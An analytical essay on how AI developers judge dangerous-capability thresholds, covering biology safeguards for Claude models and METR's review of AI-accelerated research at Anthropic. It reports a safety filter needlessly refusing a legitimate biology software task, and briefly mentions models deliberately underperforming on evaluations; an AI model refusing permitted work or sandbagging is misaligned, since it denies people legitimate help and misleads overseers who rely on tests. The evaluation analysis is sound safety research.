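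Needless safeguards do get in the way of legitimate work. In June 2026, Rob Patro, who writes software that biologists use to measure gene activity, asked Claude Fable 5 to plan the translation of one of these programs into another programming language. According to Patro's *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), the safety filter immediately rejected the request and offered to pass it to an older model. Two months later, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing.

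Suppose that update also reduced the harm from needless safeguards by 85%, without letting more dangerous requests through. If the harm from missing safeguards had been 20 times as large, it would now be 133 times as large, and the cut-off for applying safeguards would fall from about 5% to 0.7%. So a developer that makes its safeguards more precise has a reason to apply them earlier.

A 5% cut-off is also demanding for the people who supply the evidence. Suppose five specialists put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The median, 3%, is below the cut-off, but the mean, 9.2%, is above it. If the developer has no reason to trust one specialist more than another, it should use the mean, because expected loss depends on the average probability. The median would still be 3% however high the most worried specialist's estimate was.

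Uplift trials also need to be interpreted differently when the aim is to rule out danger. Researchers usually report whether an effect is statistically significant, which protects them from announcing an effect that isn't there. Somebody assessing safety worries instead about missing a real effect, and so should look at the top of the confidence interval. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, is evidence against a huge effect but could not rule out a doubling.

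A low success rate on a test can understate the risk, because an attacker can try again. A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, so testers should report the results of repeated attempts as well as the average success rate.

### Ruling out and ruling in

If every dangerous system can do some easy task, then a system that can't do it isn't dangerous. But being able to do the task doesn't show that a system is dangerous, because many harmless systems can do it too.

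Suppose specialists start with a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. The table uses invented pass rates to show how that estimate should change after four kinds of test:

| Test | Dangerous systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, strong elicitation | 98% | 60% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Easy, weak elicitation | 70% | 45% | 28% | 12% |
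| Hard, strong elicitation | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Saturated | 100% | 100% | 20% | (nobody fails) |

For example, the chance of danger after failing the easy test with strong elicitation is

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.40) ≈ 1.2%

Only that result brings the probability below the 5% cut-off. Failing the hard test is much less reassuring, because most dangerous systems would fail it too. A saturated test, which every recent model passes, doesn't change the estimate. Developers should therefore be suspicious of a safety argument that rests on saturated tests, or one in which the model fails only very hard tests.

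The virology test was useful evidence only while AI did poorly on it. When AI scored below ordinary virologists, its low score was some reassurance that it couldn't guide a beginner through an experiment. Once AI matched the best team, the score no longer offered that reassurance, but it also didn't prove that beginners could use the advice, and in the laboratory they gained little from it.

Weak elicitation most undermines evidence that a model is safe. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations in its first year of threshold testing had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. The company's log of policy updates still includes this admission, along with its view that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low (Anthropic, 2026).

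Practice has since improved. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested versions without safety training, which don't refuse dangerous questions. Its final report included the scores of every version it had tested during training. OpenAI also tests versions that almost never refuse, and regards the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If a model might be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes this or for a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

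### A margin for growth between tests

A result also ages. At Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow in six months by a factor of

2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

Suppose specialists decide that a system becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the developer tests every six months. The developer should act when a test shows about 13 hours, because a system could pass 40 hours before the next test. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of two, the developer should act when a test shows about six hours.

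A six-hour threshold leaves a wide margin before a danger that begins at 40 hours. But at this rate of growth, an accurately measured system goes from six hours to 40 in less than ten months, so the safeguards would take effect roughly that far in advance. When progress was slower, the same margin would have meant years of needless restrictions.

Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer based on the scale of training. The company dropped the fixed number in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature for it to predict the right buffer with confidence. The 2024 version instead called for informal estimates of how further progress would change a model's results. The July 2026 policy has no such requirement, even though it calls for a full risk report only every three to six months, with an extra analysis when a significantly more capable model comes out.

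Anthropic's objection to false precision is reasonable, especially in biology. The 3.6-month figure comes mostly from software tasks, and skill at designing a virus may not grow at the same rate. But uncertainty about the growth rate is a reason for a wider margin, and outsiders can't judge whether a developer's margin is wide enough unless the developer states it. Testers could estimate a rate for biology by running the same unsaturated tests on several successive models.

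### What to ask of tests, experts and exposure scores

Testers should determine whether a system can complete a task. Once someone can run the test, experts have no advantage in judging this, as their forecasts for the virology test showed.

Testers can't measure the harm itself, because nobody can responsibly build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps. They have to use harmless or partial tasks instead, and they need specialists to say which tasks matter. Experts in the field developed OpenAI's biology tests, for example, which cover five stages from the first idea to the weapon's release. A model could do very well on a stage that was never difficult, such as finding published background reading, without adding any risk.

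Experts also need to judge what a score implies about real-world risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. Taken at face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

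Experts in the same study also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought that these measures together could remove most of the added risk. An AI company can't credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction, because part of it depends on DNA companies and legislators.

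Experts in biology and biosecurity also overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, so they may have overestimated the epidemic risk for the same reason. No test can replace the experts here, but developers can ask them to split an estimate into parts. Developers can measure how much AI improves a beginner's chance of growing a virus. They should use a range of expert answers for the number of people who would try to cause an epidemic, since that can't be measured.

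It also helps to ask experts what possible scores would mean before they know the results, so that the results can't influence their interpretation. The experts in the epidemic study said what a top virology score would mean for the risk before they knew that AI had reached it. A developer could likewise have outside specialists record, before each round of testing, which scores would lead them to recommend safeguards.

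Exposure scores are of very little use for judging safety thresholds. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric concerns time saved by average workers in ordinary jobs, while the higher biology thresholds concern rare specialists and work that appears in no job database. A high score for a task such as planning experiments might give testers an idea for a test, but a low score doesn't justify skipping one. This is particularly true of tasks that require physical work, which raters mark as unexposed even though a model may give good advice about them.

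### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to a model for the first time, although it had not concluded that the model, Claude Opus 4, crossed the lower weapons threshold. In the model's *System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out" the risk and described the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

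The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. In Anthropic's trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who planned without it. That was well below the fivefold gain that Anthropic had taken as a sign of significant risk, but high enough to leave doubt about the danger.

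People without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%. Unless the scale went above 100%, no model could have reached that mark, so failing to reach it would not have ruled anything out.

People who want evidence of a real-world effect before a developer restricts a model have a serious case against this decision. Nobody can prove that a system will never help anyone do harm, so "cannot rule out" may cover every capable model, and the restrictions hinder legitimate biologists. The laboratory trial of models from the same period later found no significant benefit for beginners. On this view, Anthropic mistook good answers to test questions for practical help, as the forecasters did.

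The "cannot rule out" standard did not cover everything, at least in 2025. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but without the stricter safeguards, because it judged that Sonnet 4 hadn't improved enough to need them. It also ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards on Opus 4. A developer can apply the standard and still distinguish between models if some of its tests are hard enough for current models to fail.

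The trial was also no use to Anthropic in May 2025, because the results came nine months later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, software time horizons grow more than fivefold in nine months. A developer that always waits for such a trial will make decisions about models that few people still use. If it waits for evidence of an effect outside the laboratory, it may not get that evidence until an attack has happened.

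If omitting needed safeguards is anywhere near 20 times as harmful as adding unneeded ones, Anthropic made the better decision by acting on its doubt about Opus 4, even if the model turns out to have been harmless. Anthropic also had working safeguards before it was sure it needed them. By September 2026, it had gone from being unable to rule out the lower threshold to judging, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI took a similar approach in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology.

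There is now some evidence from actual use. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests the threat isn't purely hypothetical, but it doesn't show that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude made building one easier.

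### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

By November 2026, the higher threshold was the difficult one to judge. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare specialists needed for a new weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 when it released that model in November.

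"Some uncertainty" about whether a model has a capability could mean a 3% chance that it does, or a 30% chance. If missing the capability would do 20 times as much harm as adding needless safeguards, safeguards are justified at 30% but not at 3%. In 2025, doubt about whether the lower threshold had been reached was enough for Anthropic to act. In 2026, it described its doubt about the higher threshold but still treated the models as below it.

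Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Because the public version already had these safeguards, the judgment affected only the further protection that a model past the higher threshold calls for. For such models, Anthropic plans to guard against a wider range of dangerous uses, and it recommends that the industry also secure them against theft by well-resourced attackers.

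The wording of a threshold can also affect whether a model crosses it. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current wording, about replacing rare specialists, took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the release of Mythos 5. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientist might have crossed the 2025 threshold but not the current one. Anthropic says the change better reflects the threat it is worried about, which may be right. But a developer that changes a definition shortly before using it should publish its judgment under both versions.

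*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September decision, notes that the decision relied on evaluations that took a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May. Human evaluations are probably better for judging whether a model can replace a leading scientist, but they are hard to repeat for every model release, and Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months.

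Requiring a demonstrated effect is even less practical here than for the lower threshold, because the demonstration would be a new weapon. The closest safe substitute is to give well-funded teams a harmless design problem that normally needs one of a few hundred specialists, then compare teams that have such a specialist with teams that have the model instead. If the teams with the model did much worse, despite good elicitation and enough time to learn to use it, that would be far better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than a low score on a written test.

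*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the lower and higher thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to making a weapon. It notes that Anthropic introduced protections for the higher risk with Mythos 5 although the company judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Warning levels would make this informal practice visible, but they would also create more definitions to argue over and revise, and a published probability would serve much of the same purpose.

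Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that tests like these would warn of a sudden jump in ability. A safety margin based on a doubling time has the same weakness, because it depends on growth continuing at a similar rate. Testing several versions of a model during training, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, gives a developer a chance to notice a jump and add safeguards before release.

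## A threshold judged in practice: automated AI research at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company fears that such AI could speed up progress until nobody can respond in time, or let an authoritarian government build a lead that keeps growing. This danger should be easier to measure than a biological one, because Anthropic's staff already use its models for research every day. But in 2026 the company's tests became too easy to measure further gains, and it had to rely heavily on its staff's judgment.

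### A survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to fully automating research in important fields. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. The model had saturated most tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

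METR examined this argument, along with unpublished details of the survey, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR's main criticism was of the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up by direct message. It explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, published in May, METR called this a miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it.

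Anthropic's explanation may be right. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that anyone had come under strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Anyone who had ticked "unlikely" because of a similar misunderstanding kept that answer, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable.

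The wording also leaned towards ruling the threshold out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The survey's title and opening line told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model needed ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. METR considered these problems minor and was more worried that staff might be poor judges of AI's effect on their work, as the programmers in its own trial had been.

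### What 16 answers can rule out

Suppose that the 16 people were a random sample of Anthropic's research staff and all of them said no. If a share s of the whole staff would say yes, the chance that nobody in the sample does is (1 − s)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

So even a unanimous no would be compatible with up to about 17% of the staff thinking the model could replace an entry-level researcher. If the person who never answered would have said yes, that limit rises to about 26%.

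Neither figure is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If every researcher at Anthropic put that probability at 40%, all of them would tick "under 50%", and a survey of them all would find no one who said yes. Yet their estimate would be eight times the 5% cut-off that applies when missing a danger is 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards. A bigger sample would lower the 17% but wouldn't fix this problem. METR suggested adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage, which would help much more.

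METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have disagreed. A developer that has to decide before release doesn't yet have months of public use to draw on, so Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer in February on evidence that was too weak to support it.

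METR also thought Anthropic was asking the wrong question. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously, yet Anthropic could still truthfully say that AI had not fully automated research.

### Four times as productive at what?

By April, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and its threshold was a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that, according to a survey, AI had made its staff about four times as productive. It estimated that AI would have to help them roughly ten times as much to double overall progress.

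Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that outsiders couldn't tell what the figure meant. Redwood Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, points out that "four times as productive" could mean any of these:

- AI helps as much as if everyone at the company worked, talked and thought four times as fast.
- AI helps as much as if the company had four times as many equally skilled people.
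- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Working four times as fast is worth much more than having four times the staff, because many research steps have to happen one after another. The last meaning can describe a fairly small gain, since people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research's own rough guess was that AI helped as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast. It also published a simple model for converting such a figure into overall progress:

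progress in algorithms = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, progress in algorithms goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, which staff speed doesn't affect. Overall progress therefore becomes

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76

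times as fast. The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. Working through the same formula with each of them gives:

| Exponent for staff speed | Overall progress if staff are 1.55 times as fast | If staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 times |
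| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 times |

A true fourfold speed-up could thus fall well short of Anthropic's threshold or exceed it, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured. None of the three exponents supports Anthropic's claim that a doubling would take about ten times as much uplift, or around 40-fold. That claim would make sense if the survey mostly recorded a general feeling that AI was helpful, but then the fourfold figure would be almost useless as evidence.

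Redwood Research also found a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that any speedup from AI in developing Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so it was little evidence about Mythos Preview itself. But if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers a more objective figure than the survey: the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated that this implies a researcher's output has more than doubled, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagreed. Kwa's assumption is a big one, because AI makes code so easy to produce that people tend to write more than they need.

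### The August report

In June, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as well below its human engineers in AI research, with progress on the expected trend. Anthropic was less confident in its *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company now saw signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating. The company also had a stronger model, "Model 2", that it would keep for internal use.

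The report treats a doubling of progress due to AI as an early warning of what Anthropic really fears, a runaway process that increases effective scale a thousandfold or more in one year. By the time its models reach the early-warning threshold, the company plans to have much stronger security, complete logs of its AI development that AI can search for problems, and better checks of its models' behaviour. If the models have already crossed the threshold, Anthropic is late with any of these safeguards it lacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the company was not close to having them all.

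Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", though according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) it did so with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. One newer test, CoBench, still had room. It uses problems that Anthropic's staff ran into and solved in the past, and measures how often a model can find the underlying cause. Mowshowitz gives these scores:

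| | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

The measured scores are compared with an 85% mark that is a judgment, since no model has ever replaced Anthropic's researchers and there is therefore no known score that goes with that ability. CoBench also leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This keeps the test difficult, but Model 2's score of 62.8% therefore understates the share of the original problems it could diagnose. Finding the cause of a known problem is also only part of a researcher's job, which includes deciding what is worth studying.

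Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by more than 12 percentage points on CoBench, but it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of AI ability, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and didn't spend much effort on its other skills. If so, a general index could miss the improvements that matter most for this threshold.

Anthropic publicly concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less sure in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

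METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

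The two organisations disagreed less about the evidence than these conclusions suggest. A factor of 1.97 is so close to the threshold that, allowing for small errors, the true value could be on either side. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the lower biology threshold in 2025, it said so and acted as if the model had. This time it published the more reassuring part of its judgment and mentioned its doubt only in the private report.

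### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators usually see much less than METR did that autumn. When METR (2026) checked the research abilities of Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it had ten working days of access to the model and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member.

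METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the work of the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's measurements rather than making new ones.

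Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that somebody can grade. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

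### The capability index

The main published measurement behind this conclusion is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The index adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, because ten more points on a hard one may represent more progress than ten more on an easy one. This lets researchers compare a 2024 model with a 2026 model even if the older tests have saturated.

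To measure acceleration, METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9 times, and one year would bring nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR's actual results were:

| | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
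| Range under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If a model goes from solving half of one benchmark to solving half of a harder one, how much it has progressed depends on how much harder the second one is, which researchers have to estimate. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption produces the whole range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the index alone can't show whether progress hardly changed or almost tripled.

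The estimate of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR thinks the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models. That would make the later rise look too steep, and 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including those models could distort the comparison. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

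Data from unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. With public models alone, the data could reflect a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent internal models, which kept to the faster trend. People outside Anthropic could not have seen this from its releases.

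### How much was due to AI

An acceleration counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It judged that by October 2026 AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

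That 80% is an opinion. Measuring it would take a second Anthropic with the same people and computers but no AI assistance. METR relied on interviews and internal data instead. Anthropic's staff as a whole had no consensus. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

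In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If everyone were doing everything 12 times as fast, which is the strongest sense of the claim in Redwood Research's terms, overall progress would be nearly three times as fast as before under the formula.

The formula can also be applied in reverse to METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.55, this corresponds to staff working about 3.8 times as fast. So the fourfold figure from April, which Redwood Research had good reason to doubt at the time, could be about right for October. This falls well short of confirming the April figure, because the result depends heavily on the exponent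 and Anthropic had better models by October.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Some of the people best placed to predict therefore seem to have underestimated how much AI would help AI researchers, whereas forecasters in the 2025 trials overestimated how much it would help beginners and programmers.

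### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. By Cotra's account, the July policy sets two conditions:

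1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

METR's conclusions meet both conditions if "about twice" counts as double and AI only has to account for most of the increase. A stricter reader could require AI alone to double the pace. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, overall progress would then have to be 2.25 times as fast, an increase of 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. METR's main estimate from the index is below 2.25, but its confidence interval includes that figure.

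The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research by 2025, progress without it would have been slower than this baseline, and the true acceleration is greater than METR's estimate. The true acceleration is smaller if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during that period. The policy refers to progress in general, so someone could accept METR's figure for well-specified tasks and still doubt that progress on everything else has doubled in speed. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but their time horizons can't show that its pace has doubled.

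An early warning is supposed to come before anyone is sure. Anthropic put the factor just below two in its private report, so the chance that it had crossed the threshold was probably somewhat under a half. Even if missing the warning were only five times as bad as preparing too early, acting would be justified at any probability above 17%. Anthropic should therefore have treated the threshold as crossed in August, and hurried to finish the safeguards it had planned for that point. The case against this is that METR and Anthropic both considered the actual risk of catastrophe low, so a few months' delay may have done no harm, although a warning is most useful while the risk is still low.

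### What the public can't check

Readers can examine the index results and METR's reasoning about them, but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Bot Mutiny lists some of what is missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue and whether "about twice" deserves more confidence than the index alone justifies.

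Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

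This reason has some merit, because a company worried about runaway AI progress shouldn't publish instructions for speeding it up. It also suits Anthropic, since the secrecy protects its lead over competitors. METR did not endorse this reason, and wrote that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Trusting METR is reasonable, but it has limits. METR chose its own methods and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This was an improvement on the review of the February report, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team also discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Midway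 through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

A second group with the same access could at least show whether others would reach the same judgment as METR. The 80% estimate would be a good place to start, because two teams could each write down a figure before seeing the other's. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted assessment.
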